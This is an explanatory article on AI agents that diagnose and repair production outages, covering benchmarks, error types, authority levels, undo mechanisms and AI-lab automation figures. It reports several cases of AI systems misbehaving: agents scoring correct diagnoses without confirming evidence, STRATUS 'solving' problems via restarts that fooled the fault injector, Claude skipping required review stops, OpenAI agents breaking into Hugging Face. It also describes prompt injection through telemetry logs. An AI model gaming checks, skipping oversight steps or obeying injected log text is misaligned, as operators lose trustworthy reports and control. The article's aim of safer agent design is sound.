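An agent that checks only $M_1$ and $M_2$ can guess the mismatch and get full marks for the diagnosis without confirming that the mismatch exists. GPT-5 gave correct diagnoses with incomplete evidence in 33.1 per cent of OnlineBoutique cases and 29.4 per cent of TrainTicket cases. It was right in about 68 per cent of cases on each system, so more than two fifths of its correct diagnoses lacked some of the evidence.

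The researchers then audited 100 such investigations by three models to see whether their standard was too strict. In 73, the agent had stopped at a telling log message or event without looking for the setting behind it. In 22, it had guessed from evidence that fitted several explanations. Only 5 had established the cause by a valid route that the researchers had missed. One agent correctly blamed a deliberate delay in a product catalogue's code after seeing response times jump from 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds, but it had never opened the code.

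This matters even when the answer is right. The agents picked their answers from a list of possible components and faults, which makes a lucky guess more likely than in a real outage. A partly traced cause can also lead to a poor repair. Shan and Ratchford describe an alert about a program that kept crashing. An early version of Datadog's agent correctly reported that the program had run out of memory, but a later version found that unusually large messages had used the memory up. In the payment failure, an engineer who reads only "out of memory" might give the service more memory, which the cache would also fill.

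More thorough investigation can close much of the gap. When Wang and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 in Codex instead of a basic loop of reasoning and queries, the share of TrainTicket cases with complete evidence rose from 38 to 81 per cent, and accuracy from 55 to 67 per cent. The agent also processed about 60 per cent more text. On OnlineBoutique, accuracy with Codex was 86 per cent, above the 78 per cent in the main comparison, where agents had 20 steps instead of 50. Another coding agent took more steps than Codex on TrainTicket and did worse, so the number of steps alone doesn't determine the result.

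### How investigations go wrong

ThinkDepth.ai named the wrong service in 154 investigations, 50 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 104 with Qwen3.5-Plus. Lu and colleagues classified the errors in all of them, and one investigation can contain several errors. The table applies some of their categories to the payment failure.

| Error | What it would look like in the payment failure | Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.5-Plus |
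|---|---|---|---|
| No comparison with a normal period | Treating an everyday memory peak as part of the outage | 26.0% | 51.9% |
| Untested link between services | Blaming payments for checkout's delay without looking at a trace of a call | 54.0% | 68.3% |
| No check of a named component's resources | Never looking at the payment service's memory | 34.0% | 63.5% |
| No check of the order of events | Assuming that retries filled the memory | 4.0% | 8.7% |
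| Missing data read as good health | Clearing a stalled server because it logs no errors | 30.0% | 44.2% |
| Loudest signal taken for the cause | Blaming checkout because it raises the most alerts | 42.0% | 32.7% |
| Caller and called service confused | Reading checkout's record of a timeout as a fault in checkout | 86.0% | 61.5% |

Sonnet confused the two sides of a call in 43 of its 500 cases, compared with 64 for Qwen. Its 86 per cent is nevertheless the higher percentage because the percentages refer only to failed investigations, and Sonnet had half as many of them. Sonnet also checked the resources of a specific component in 83 per cent of its investigations, compared with 17 per cent for Qwen. This check could decide the outcome for a memory problem.

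Agents commonly mistake a symptom for the cause. Gong and colleagues saw agents focus on the most visible problem, especially when the fault lay several services away. In one of Huang and colleagues' cases, an agent found the right time window but blamed a counter of network errors because it had jumped the most. That counter was always erratic under load, so an engineer who had worked with the system for a year would probably have ignored it. The cause was an overloaded processor in another component, whose reading had risen much less in absolute terms but from a base near zero.

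Wang and colleagues describe some agents that committed to the first abnormal service they inspected and others that kept repeating queries after they had already seen decisive evidence. In Lu and colleagues' study, failed investigations generally took more rounds of queries than successful ones, so a long investigation does not show that the agent was careful.

Agents can also produce false evidence. Wang and colleagues mention agents that tested a connection on the wrong port (the numbered address at which a program listens), got a genuine error, and treated it as part of the outage. Because the error is in the logs, an engineer reading the agent's report would have to notice that the query was wrong to catch the mistake. Gong and colleagues report that the weakest of their five models proposed an implausible cause in roughly 40 per cent of incidents.

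In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) tried to separate reasoning errors from data-handling errors. They gave six models ready-made alerts and a map of the system's components, so the models didn't have to write code or search raw telemetry. Across 48,000 simulated runs, they distinguished 16 types of reasoning failure, some of which predicted whether the final answer would be correct. A language model labelled the failures, and people rated its judgements. The models still failed under these conditions, so better tools for finding data won't solve the whole problem.

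Knowing the typical errors helps prevent them. Lu and colleagues added checks for the errors they had catalogued and tested these checks on two other benchmarks. Accuracy rose in every combination of agent and model, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points.

### What tests with injected faults leave out

Most of these benchmarks rely on faults that researchers inject, for instance by changing a setting or slowing a network. The researchers therefore know the correct answer and can present the same failure to every agent. Zhao and colleagues accept such tests as evidence of which method is more accurate, but not of how a method would behave in failures that arise on their own.

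Tests with injected faults can make agents look better at diagnosis than they are. Wang and colleagues drew up 800 faults and discarded 46 that didn't produce stable or diagnosable symptoms. They also kept only cases where an agent could observe every fact it needed, and each case has a single fault. In production, failures with confusing symptoms still have to be diagnosed, the decisive log may not exist, and two things can break at once.

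The bias can also run in the other direction, and GPT-5's score of zero on the hard TrainTicket cases may underestimate how it would do on the payment failure. In those cases, a separate tool slows the network or overloads a processor without leaving an explicit clue. A real slowdown often follows a release or a new setting that an investigator could find in the change records. In the payment failure, comparing the two versions gives a strong hint.

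A subtler problem is that only the injected fault counts as a correct answer. If researchers put the unlimited cache into the payment service, an agent that names checkout's retries as the cause gets no credit, even if limiting retries would do more to prevent the next outage.

Benchmarks built from real failures have other weaknesses. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* notes that OpenRCA's queries include the number of root causes to find, which engineers don't get with an alert. The benchmark also lacks a verified period of normal operation for comparison, which makes it harder. Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis* objects that in some cases the evidence is too incomplete or ambiguous to support the labelled answer, so an agent can only match a pattern. The objection is reasonable, though Traversal sells a competing product.

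*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) uses public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, Atlassian and GitHub instead of telemetry. A model receives a description of the incident and has to predict the root cause and the mitigation in its own words. Companies write these reports after the incident, so the researchers removed sentences that gave the answer away. The reports include engineers' reasoning and effects on customers, which telemetry often lacks. But the researchers had to exclude reports without a stated cause or mitigation, so the benchmark contains no incidents that remained unexplained. Predictions are also judged against the cause and mitigation that the company chose to publish.

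Gong and colleagues argue in their summary that agents would do even worse in production than on their benchmark, because real systems are larger and depend on undocumented knowledge. Some of the researchers work for Traversal, which has an interest in showing that general models aren't enough. One of their reasons could also favour agents in production, because the benchmark's agents start every task without experience of the system, while a company could give its agent notes from past incidents. Huang and colleagues built a harness that collects such lessons, and average accuracy over four models rose from 36.1 to 59.0 per cent.

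### Is there one root cause?

Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents in medicine and other complex systems, rejected the search for a root cause in his 1998 essay *How Complex Systems Fail*. He argued that such systems have many layers of defence, so a serious failure needs several smaller faults to combine. Since each fault is necessary but not sufficient, he thought no single one should be called the cause. In his view, people name one because they want something specific to blame.

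The payment outage fits this description fairly well. Memory would have stayed level if the cache had had a size limit. A limit on retries wouldn't have prevented the payment service from slowing down, but it would have kept extra calls from making the slowdown worse. An alert on memory might have warned the team at 14:20, and a longer trial on one server might have exposed the leak before customers noticed. Each of these conditions contributed, and different teams are responsible for them.

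Cook's objection applies most strongly to a tool that names a single cause. Even a correct answer, such as "payment service, memory leak", directs attention to the payment team and leaves the retries in place. Another slow release or a slow bank can then cause the same kind of pile-up. A more useful report would list each contributing condition, the evidence for it, and how the outage would have gone without that condition.

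The objection is weaker against Zhao and colleagues' definition, which allows several root causes. An engineer in the middle of an outage also needs a specific place to start, which "many factors combined" doesn't provide. Sometimes the first repair is obvious. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, a program tried to reach its database on port 34001 when the database was listening on 3306, and correcting the port number would fix the failure. Cook could reply that someone should still ask why no test caught the wrong number. The two positions are compatible if the team treats the first repair as a way to restore service and not as the full explanation.

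Benchmarks that score a single answer encourage developers to build tools that give one. OpenRCA 2.0 is an improvement because it requires the complete set of causes, and the average of 20.7 per cent suggests that this is much harder for models. But its labels still come from faults that researchers injected, so they would presumably not include a design weakness already in the system, such as checkout's retry rule.

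### What people still have to judge

Somebody has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to act on, considering both the odds and the harm a mistake would do. Odds of 18:1 may be enough for a five-minute rollback but not for moving all payment records to another database. A team can write down such thresholds in advance, along with what an agent has permission to change.

People make this mistake too. Huang and colleagues describe an incident at a large cloud company in which an engineer saw database sessions drop from 391 to 52 and concluded that the database was closing connections. Half an hour later, a colleague reported that fixing the database hadn't helped. The cause was a component whose processor use had jumped from 1.6 to 98 per cent. Like many of the agents, the engineer had trusted the most dramatic number, and corrected the error only after the repair failed. The accuracy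 tables in these studies compare agents with one another, not with engineers on the same cases, so they don't establish that people diagnose better.

Choosing which contributing cause to act on is partly a matter of preference. The payment team can give the cache a limit in an afternoon. Limiting retries protects the shop from any slowdown in the payment service, but some purchases that would have gone through on the third attempt will then fail. An agent can estimate how many sales would be lost, and the shop's owners have to decide whether to accept that loss.

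The records are also incomplete. An agent can report that a server sent no logs for ten minutes, but it can't tell from the missing logs alone whether the server was idle, frozen or disconnected. An engineer may have changed a setting by hand without recording it. Much of what people know about a system, such as which counters are always erratic, isn't written down, though teams can document some of it. After the database incident, the engineer noted that session counts are unreliable on their own, and solved a similar incident six days later by going straight to the processor readings.

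The reasons for a design decision are harder to recover than logs and metrics. If the checkout team chose three retries because of an unreliable bank connection and nobody wrote an architecture decision record (ADR), an agent could read every log and every line of code and still recommend removing the retries. Somebody would have to ask the people who made the choice, if they still work there.

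## Letting an agent act during an incident

An agent with only read access can mislead the engineer about the cause of the payment outage, but the engineer may still notice the mistake before anything changes. If the agent also has write access, it can restart servers, reroute traffic or replace a release, so its mistakes affect customers directly.

Automated repair is older than language models. *Enhancing Network Failure Mitigation with Performance-Aware Ranking* (2023) reports that Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, used automation for nearly 80 per cent of its incidents. In such systems, operators list a few possible repairs for each type of failure, and a program picks the best one for the incident. A language model can also plan repairs that nobody listed, which could help with unfamiliar failures but makes the agent's behaviour harder to predict.

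An agent may also be ready to act long before anyone can explain the outage. Chen, Pan and colleagues point out in *STRATUS* (2025) that operators can move programs off a faulty machine without knowing which part of it broke.

### From a proposal to a change in production

Suppose an agent has established by 14:50 that only the eight payment servers running the new release are slow, and proposes rolling them back to the previous one. Zhao and colleagues recommend putting several controls between such a proposal and the running system.

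The first control is to give the agent typed tools, each of which accepts only certain kinds of input and is labelled as a read, test or write tool. Read tools query logs and metrics, test tools run health checks or replay traffic, and write tools change the running service. The shop might offer a rollback tool that accepts only a service name, a version number and a list of servers. An agent with a general command line could carry out the same rollback, but it could also delete the database.

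A broker, a program between the agent and the platform, checks each call against the shop's policy, removes passwords and other secrets, and keeps a record. The shop should also apply least privilege by giving each tool only the permissions its job requires. The rollback tool can then replace releases of the payment service but can't access payment records.

These limits have to be built into the software because a model can ignore written instructions, as Claude did when it skipped the required review stops in Cervantes and colleagues' design experiments. Zhao and colleagues also warn that telemetry can contain text that manipulates an agent. A customer might type an instruction into the delivery notes, and the checkout might copy it into a log that the agent reads. The instruction can do far less harm if the agent's only write tool rolls back payment releases.

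Before the rollback runs, the broker checks its preconditions. The previous release must still exist and be able to read any records the new release wrote, and nobody else can be changing the payment service at the same time. The agent then previews which version each of the eight servers would get. Some platforms also offer a dry run, which goes through a command without changing anything. The rollback then needs approval, either from the engineer on call or from a rule that people wrote earlier.

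The tool rolls back one server, and the agent watches it for perhaps five minutes before touching the other seven. The team has defined recovery in advance as payment calls on that server back under the latency target, memory no longer climbing, and no new errors. A message that the rollback command succeeded shows only that the platform carried out the command, not that the server recovered. If the checks fail, the tool restores the server to its previous state and pages the engineer. Engineers also use "rollback" for this undoing of a failed repair.

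Throughout this process, the agent may take an action without asking only if people have approved that kind of action in advance. The rule that the shop's operations team wrote in spring lets it roll back any release less than an hour old. At 14:50 the payment release is 50 minutes old, so the agent may roll it back. By 15:05 the agent may have much better evidence, but it has to ask a person because the release is more than an hour old. The one-hour limit is crude, and the precondition that checks for unreadable records protects the shop better.

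A write can also succeed without the agent learning of it. If an agent issues a refund and the network loses the reply, trying again pays the customer twice. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures recovery separately from task skill, found severe duplicate effects when acknowledgements went missing. Its main tests used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, so stronger agents may well do better. It is safer to check whether the first call took effect before repeating it.

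### Few systems have acted in tests

Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems built on language models and classified each by what it did in its tests rather than by what its designers intended. Fourteen gave advice (L1). Six chose their own queries but changed nothing (L2). None worked as a supervised operator, which carries out a step after a person approves it (L3). Two acted within fixed limits without asking for approval (L4).

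The gap at L3 is odd, since most people would think first of requiring approval before each action. It may exist because studying this arrangement takes more of engineers' time. Researchers can score advice against old incidents and leave a fully automatic agent running overnight in a test environment, but to test supervised action they need engineers present to approve each step.

The audit covers published research and excludes claims made only in marketing, so it doesn't cover everything companies run. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) describes an agent outside the audit, DualLane, which executes its plans in a median of 4.2 seconds and had an agent-induced error rate of 7.1 per cent after more than a year in production. That rate is hard to judge without knowing how serious the errors were, since an error could be anything from a wasted query to a longer outage. According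 to the same review, every production report it found came from the operator that had built the agent, and nobody has independently replicated one.

Zhao and colleagues also grade the evidence behind each system. The grade applies to the part that researchers tested, so running a data collector in production doesn't raise the grade of a diagnosis tested only offline.

| Grade | Setting | What it can show | Example |
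|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | A concept without validation | That a design is feasible | Left out of the audit |
| E1 | A benchmark, often with injected faults | Which method is more accurate | STRATUS |
| E2 | Past production incidents, analysed offline | Accuracy on realistic cases, with the benefit of hindsight | Models that suggested causes for over 40,000 Microsoft incidents |
| E3 | A deployment or a user study | That people use the system | Nissist |
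| E4 | A controlled comparison in production | Whether service improves, and at what cost in side effects | Narya |

Twelve of the 22 systems have E3 evidence, mostly for advice or investigation. Neither of the two that acted, Nissist and STRATUS, has E4 evidence. The only E4 result in the survey belongs to Narya, an older system without a language model. Zhao and colleagues explain that evidence is thinner for systems with more authority because testing real actions exposes production to the errors researchers want to measure.

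The grades rank settings, so a higher grade doesn't mean that a system is safer or was tested more thoroughly. Nissist's E3 comes from a study of five incidents. STRATUS has only E1, but its evaluation covered 31 repair problems and measured what happened after a repair failed.

### Nissist and the steps in a guide

*Nissist* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2024) starts from troubleshooting guides, in which Microsoft teams write down how to handle known problems. Among about 1,000 severe incidents, those with a guide took 60 per cent less time to mitigate on average. Teams probably write guides for the problems they understand best, so the guides may not account for all of the difference.

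A language model breaks the guides, and notes from past incidents, into small units. Each unit has a purpose, an action, and links from the possible results to the next step. When an engineer describes a problem, Nissist finds the matching unit, runs its action if a suitable tool exists, reads the result and follows the link. If no tool exists, it hands the action to the engineer, so the available tools determine what Nissist may do itself.

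In the paper's example, an engineer reports that one service has lost its connection to another. Nissist queries network monitoring data and finds that the values have been mostly zero for half an hour. According to the guide, this means the problem is real, and the next step is to check whether it affects other groups of servers.

Twenty on-call engineers each handled five incidents, some with Nissist and some by hand. With Nissist, 77.19 per cent of the simple incidents and 52.63 per cent of the hard ones needed no human intervention, and the time to mitigation fell by 98.93 and 94.85 per cent respectively. These percentages are hard to reconcile with the design, which should have produced about 50 attempts with Nissist. No whole number of successes out of 50 or fewer gives 77.19 per cent. The study measured speed but didn't analyse rollback, so it can't show what a wrong action would have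 done.

Nissist's place at L4 is also open to doubt. An and colleagues call the process semi-automated and consider occasional human intervention necessary for safety. The steps in their worked example are queries, which change nothing. If most of the automatic steps in the study were also queries, Nissist behaved more like a read-only investigator.

### STRATUS and the undo agent

Chen and colleagues designed STRATUS to repair cloud services without people. Its detection and diagnosis agents can only read, its mitigation agent can write, and a separate undo agent reverses what the mitigation agent did.

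STRATUS measures the severity of a state $s$ as a weighted sum:

$$\mu(s) = w_1 \cdot |A| + w_2 \cdot |V| + w_3 \cdot |L|$$

Here $A$ is the set of active alerts, $V$ the set of broken service agreements and $L$ the set of unhealthy machines. A complete outage counts as infinitely severe. The mitigation agent records the state, runs its plan and measures severity again. It keeps the result only if

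$$\mu(s_{\text{after}}) \le \mu(s_{\text{before}})$$

If a plan leaves severity higher than it was at the start, the undo agent restores the recorded state. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a plan stops a service, installs a faulty version and starts it again. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so the undo agent brings it back to 15. Another plan moves programs off a machine. Severity rises from 12 to 18 during the move but ends at 9, so the change stays.

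The STRATUS paper calls this guarantee transactional no-regression and proves it under three assumptions. Only one agent may write at a time, a plan may contain only a limited number of commands (20 in STRATUS), and undoing must restore the earlier state exactly. To meet the last condition, STRATUS rejects commands it can't reverse or replaces them with reversible ones. For example, it moves a file to backup storage instead of deleting it.

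Chen and colleagues admit that perfect undo is still difficult when an action affects an application's own data or an outside system. The shop would soon have this problem, since restoring a server's configuration doesn't return money that a bank has already taken. The guarantee also applies only before and after a plan, so it doesn't cover the time when the faulty version is running and customers experience a severity of 30. The formula counts only what the shop monitors, so a repair that silences an alert but corrupts orders undetected would count as an improvement.

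Undoing actions made a large difference when Chen and colleagues ran three versions of STRATUS, all with GPT-4o, on the 13 repair problems in the AIOpsLab benchmark.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |
| Several attempts, each starting from where the last one ended | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| Several attempts, with undo in between | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |

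Retrying without undo solved only one more problem than a single attempt, probably because failed repairs had damaged the system further. The numbers are small, but the gap between 3 and 9 is hard to dismiss. AIOpsLab's agent solved 46.2 per cent of the problems and took 223 seconds on average, so STRATUS solved more but was much slower.

On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems (50 per cent), compared with 9.2 per cent for the benchmark's own agent. This result overstates STRATUS's ability because, in eight problems, it restarted the failing programs one by one, and the fault vanished only because the software that injected it didn't recognise the restarted program. Chen and colleagues concede that this may not work in real incidents, where a wrong setting or a broken disk persists after a restart.

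Benchmarks can reward such repairs. According to *Incident-Arena* (2026), AIOpsLab passes a repair if every service is up afterwards, and ITBench passes one if the alert clears. Restarting the payment service would meet either condition, at least for a while. Incident-Arena requires the agent to find and fix the fault, and it grades the fix.

These tests used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A current model would probably find the right repair in fewer attempts, but it still couldn't undo an irreversible action.

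### Narya and fifteen months of outcomes

*Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes Narya, a system Microsoft built to prevent failures in Azure. Azure's physical machines, called hosts, run virtual machines (VMs), which customers rent and use as if they were separate computers. Narya predicts which hosts will fail soon and acts before they do. The paper reports one case in which nobody responded to a prediction that a host had a 70 per cent chance of failing. The host crashed 31 hours later and took 17 VMs offline for over an hour.

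Narya chooses from a short list of actions, including doing nothing, stopping new VMs from being placed on a suspect host, moving its running VMs to another host, and restarting it. Microsoft had previously applied one fixed plan to every predicted failure, so its engineers couldn't tell whether a different action would have been better. Narya instead chooses at random with set probabilities. It might block new VMs on 60 per cent of suspect hosts, move the VMs away from 30 per cent and leave 10 per cent alone, then compare the interruptions customers suffer in each group. In a second mode, it shifts the probabilities towards the actions that have worked best but keeps trying the others.

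Continued trials also protect against outdated rules. A drop in processor speed can be a sign that a host is about to fail. If engineers later start slowing processors down to save energy, a fixed rule would treat healthy hosts as failing. Narya's measurements would show that the action no longer helps.

The main measure is the number of interruptions per 100 VMs per year. Levy and colleagues chose it over total downtime partly because frequent short interruptions can annoy customers more than a single long one. Narya had run in production for 15 months when they reported the results. Over nine experiments, interruptions were 26 per cent lower on average with Narya than with the fixed strategy. Levy and colleagues estimate that the best possible strategy would have lowered them by 35 per cent.

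This evidence is much better than any for either language-model system, but it was also easier to get because Azure has a huge number of similar hosts, few actions to choose from, and interruptions that are simple to count. The shop has ten payment servers and might see an outage like this once a year, so it can't learn which repairs work best by assigning them at random.

Later systems at Microsoft follow the same approach. *Deoxys* (2024) reports 53 per cent less VM downtime than under an older policy, and the system falls back on a different policy when its model is uncertain. *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* describes a system, in operation since 2024, that combines prediction, detection and repair and is partly based on Narya. Automatic action in production is therefore well established for narrow jobs. Zhao and colleagues expect agents to gain authority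 in the same way, through many narrow permissions rather than through one agent that may do everything.

### What a commercial agent may do by default

At least one commercial product has much less authority than STRATUS. *What is AI SRE?*, a guide from the incident-management software company Rootly, summarises the limits that Rootly's product documentation gives for its agent. The agent can start an investigation by itself when an alert matches a rule. A person has to click "Confirm" before it publishes an update on the customer's status page or takes any other destructive action in the incident channel. Its native tools can't roll back a release, restart a program, switch a feature on or off, or write code. When the evidence doesn't support a cause, the agent returns "Inconclusive".

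The agent can therefore investigate the running service but not change it. This limit applies to Rootly's own tools, so customers should check separately what any connected tool can do. Other vendors may choose different defaults.

The guide recommends granting authority for each action instead of for the product as a whole, because querying logs and switching a payment system to another database carry very different risks. It counts an action as low-risk only if it is bounded, reversible, observable and approved in advance, and the team has tested its rollback. Familiarity isn't enough, since a restart may interrupt half-finished payments even though many engineers would call it harmless out of habit.

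Rootly suggests testing whether an agent should have more authority by replaying past incidents with only the information available at the time, including at least one where the right response was to wait or ask for help. Zhao and colleagues recommend starting in a similar way, then having the agent investigate live incidents without changing anything, and then letting it take actions that people approve one at a time. The first automatic action should be frequent, reversible and easy to check. They also think a team should take authority away if people have to overrule the agent more often, or if the telemetry changes.

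### When acting at once pays

A simple calculation shows why reversibility matters so much. Suppose an agent picks the right action 90 per cent of the time, and a right action saves the shop \$15,000 by ending the outage sooner. If $p$ is the probability of being right, $S$ the saving and $C$ the cost of a wrong action, the average gain from acting at once is

$$p \cdot S - (1 - p) \cdot C$$

and the gain is positive when

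$$p > \frac{C}{S + C}$$

If a wrong action costs \$5,000, acting at once gains 0.9 × 15,000 − 0.1 × 5,000, or \$13,000, on average. It pays as long as the agent is right more than 25 per cent of the time. If a wrong action costs \$500,000, acting at once loses \$36,500 on average, and the agent would have to be right more than about 97 per cent of the time for acting to pay.

A tested way to undo an action can move it from the expensive case to the cheap one. For the shop, this could be worth more than a better model. Raising accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent still leaves an average loss of \$10,750 in the expensive case. An undo that limits the damage to \$5,000 turns the loss into a gain, even if accuracy stays at 90 per cent.

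The calculation compares acting with doing nothing, but the shop's alternative is usually to ask an engineer. Suppose waiting for approval costs \$3,000, and the engineer rejects 80 per cent of wrong actions and no right ones.

| Average result in dollars | Wrong action costs 5,000 | Wrong action costs 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts at once | +13,000 | −36,500 |
| An engineer approves first and catches 80% of mistakes | +10,400 | +500 |
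| An engineer approves first and catches 50% of mistakes | +10,250 | −14,500 |

Requiring an engineer's approval wastes money when mistakes are cheap but helps a great deal when they are expensive. Even then, the shop does better than it would by leaving the system alone only if the engineer catches at least 79 per cent of the wrong actions. This calculation leaves out the cost of having someone available at three in the morning and the right actions that a tired engineer rejects.

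The saving depends on how quickly people would have fixed the problem. If an engineer is already at work and the agent saves only \$1,000, the agent needs to be right 83 per cent of the time even when a mistake costs \$5,000. The 90 per cent figure also averages over easy and hard faults, and the agent may do worst in the incidents where a mistake costs most. A wrong action can also destroy evidence, for example when a restart clears the memory an engineer wanted to inspect.

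A team will also find it hard to tell whether an agent is accurate enough. To be 95 per cent confident that the agent's accuracy exceeds the 97 per cent threshold, the shop would need to see about 100 right actions in a row in comparable incidents. For expensive actions, a team is unlikely to collect that much evidence before it has to decide whether to let the agent act.

### Should agents respond first?

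In *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (2026), the software engineer Boris Tane argues that agents should take over the first response. He wants software that handles its own alerts, investigates, fixes what it can, and calls a person only for "something genuinely novel", with the evidence already assembled. He thinks faster development creates more operational work, until responding to alerts leaves no time to build anything. He proposes putting agents on the worst on-call rotation imaginable and giving them a tool to page a human, though he doesn't expect most teams to do this. Tane has founded a company on this idea, so he stands to gain if people accept it.

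The expected-cost calculation supports his position for frequent, reversible repairs. If a restart takes seconds and rarely does harm, the shop gains little by waking someone to approve it. Azure's experience with automated mitigation suggests the same.

Lorin Hochstein, who writes about failures in complex systems, disagrees in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). He accepts that agents will fix many incidents, but he worries about the one they can't fix. Tane assumes the agent will recognise its limits and page someone. Hochstein expects that one day agents will attempt a repair and make things worse, and that people will join only after several failed attempts. Those people will then have to understand both the original fault, which was already too hard for the agents, and everything the agents did to the system. He can imagine engineers fighting agents that keep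 trying to repair the system.

He bases this on a general argument about control systems. The more situations a controller has to handle, the more complex it must be, and the harder it is for people to predict what it will do. He cites the crash of Air France flight 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as cases where automation behaved unexpectedly. He also cites the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as evidence that agents pursue goals in ways no human colleague would. That incident was a security failure, so it is weak evidence of how often agents botch a repair.

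The STRATUS experiment gives Hochstein some direct support. When the agent had to continue from the state left by its own failed repair, it solved hardly any additional problems. People might cope better than GPT-4o did, but they would start from the same damaged system. The experiment also suggests undoing each failed attempt, which would leave people with something close to the original incident. In the situation Hochstein describes, though, an undo could wipe out an engineer's fix, because the lock in STRATUS keeps its own agents from writing at the same time but doesn't cover an engineer who is changing settings by hand. A team that lets agents respond first would need a switch that suspends their write access as soon as a person takes over.

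Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether agents stop when they should. The diagnosis benchmarks give some reason to doubt that they do, because agents in those tests often committed to a wrong explanation and kept investigating as if it were right. But those agents only had to name a cause, and an agent with a strict limit on attempts might page someone before its overconfidence did much damage.

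Average repair times can't settle the matter, because Hochstein already concedes the point for ordinary incidents. A useful trial would randomly assign similar incidents to an agent or a person, report the worst cases separately, and define success clearly. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) recommends stating whether timing ends when someone approves a plan or when the service has verifiably recovered. It also recommends counting forbidden actions that an agent attempted separately from those it carried out.

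The same paper shows how an agent's overall rollback rate can mislead. In its example, an agent oversees 40 trial changes, 20 of which contain a deliberate fault. It rolls back 18 of the faulty changes (90 per cent) and 2 of the healthy ones (10 per cent). Its overall rollback rate is 50 per cent, but a useless agent that reversed half of each group would have the same rate.

Severe incidents are rare, so even a large trial might contain none of the kind Hochstein fears. Teams could test his claim more directly with drills in which they inject faults that the agent can't repair. One group of engineers would start from the original failure, and another would take over after the agent has tried and failed. The difference in recovery time would show how much longer engineers take to recover after a failed repair. Repeating the drill with automatic undo would show how much of that delay a team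 can remove, and the team could weigh the rest against the sleep that agents save its engineers.

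## How AI laboratories divide engineering decisions

Anthropic and OpenAI build the models behind many coding agents and use those models for their own engineering. Their staff write training programs for new models, run large computer clusters and keep online services working, so they both design systems and respond to incidents. In 2026 each company published figures on how much of this work it hands over to AI. Most of the figures measure work in lines of code, hours or tasks, and give little information about who made the decisions. The figures also reflect well on tools that both companies sell.

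### Lines of code and the choices behind them

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that more than 80 per cent of the code the company merges into its official codebase comes from Claude. The share was in the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The figure counts lines that reached production and that Anthropic can trace to Claude.

The reported share of code written by AI depends heavily on what a company counts. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded about seven months later that this wasn't true even at Anthropic. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90 per cent or more, but it includes scripts and experimental code that never reach production.

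The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80 per cent of that, the remainder is still 1.6 times the 2024 amount (0.2 × 8). Some of the remainder is auto-generated or is untraced work by Claude, so people may well type less than they did. Even so, most of Claude's code adds to what people used to write rather than replacing it. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

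Line counts show who wrote a change but not who chose its design. Anthropic gives a better indication of that when it says that people still supply the goal but no longer have to supply the method. In the online shop, the goal might be that customers can pay with gift cards, and the method would include where to store the balances. If Anthropic's engineers work this way, Claude now makes some structural choices as well as writing the code, but the 80 per cent figure doesn't measure how many.

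### What it means for Claude to "lead"

Anthropic published a measure in September 2026 that comes closer to measuring decisions. Ghaffary reported for Bloomberg, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. "Leads" has a narrower meaning than the headline's "drives", which suggests that Claude sets the direction. The term comes from a scale in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), in which the research organisation Epoch AI listed the tasks involved in building AI models and rated how far AI automates each one. The table shortens Epoch AI's descriptions, and its last column is an interpretation of them, not part of the scale.

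| Level | What the AI and the person do | Who settles the choices within the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | AI adds nothing | People |
| 1, marginal | AI occasionally helps with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text | People |
| 2, assists | AI speeds up parts of the task; a person does most of the steering and reviews everything | People |
| 3, collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the calls and joins the pieces | Mostly people |
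| 4, leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output | Mostly AI |
| 5, autonomous | AI works from end to end with little or no human involvement | AI |

For dividing decisions, the important step is from level 3 to level 4, where people stop making decisions during the work and mainly set the request and judge the result. Level 4 here differs from L4 on the authority scale, which describes what a system may do without asking. An agent that writes an entire program and then waits for approval can lead the task with no more than L3 authority. At level 5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system would find a problem, work out what to do, build and test a solution, and deploy it. Anthropic found no work at that level.

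According to Globaia, whose website charts data on AI progress, Anthropic made the measurement by dividing its research and development into 378 kinds of task and having Claude rate how much of each it did in a given month. Claude based its ratings on Slack messages and other internal records. The share of the work that Claude led rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 12 per cent in May and 26 per cent in August. By August, more than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or 4, whereas most of it had been at level 2 a year earlier.

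Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with those of its staff. The two agreed exactly in 59 per cent of cases and were within one level of each other in 97 per cent. The second figure means little because nearly all the work is at level 3 or 4. A rater who always answered "3" would be within one level for all of that work and would never find a task that Claude led. One-level errors would also change the 26 per cent figure, though errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out. Two staff members who rated the same task agreed exactly only 35 per cent of the time, so people evidently disagree about where collaborating ends and leading begins. The rise over six months is probably real, since it would take a large change in how Claude rates tasks to produce it otherwise, but the exact share is uncertain.

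### Goals and verdicts that people keep

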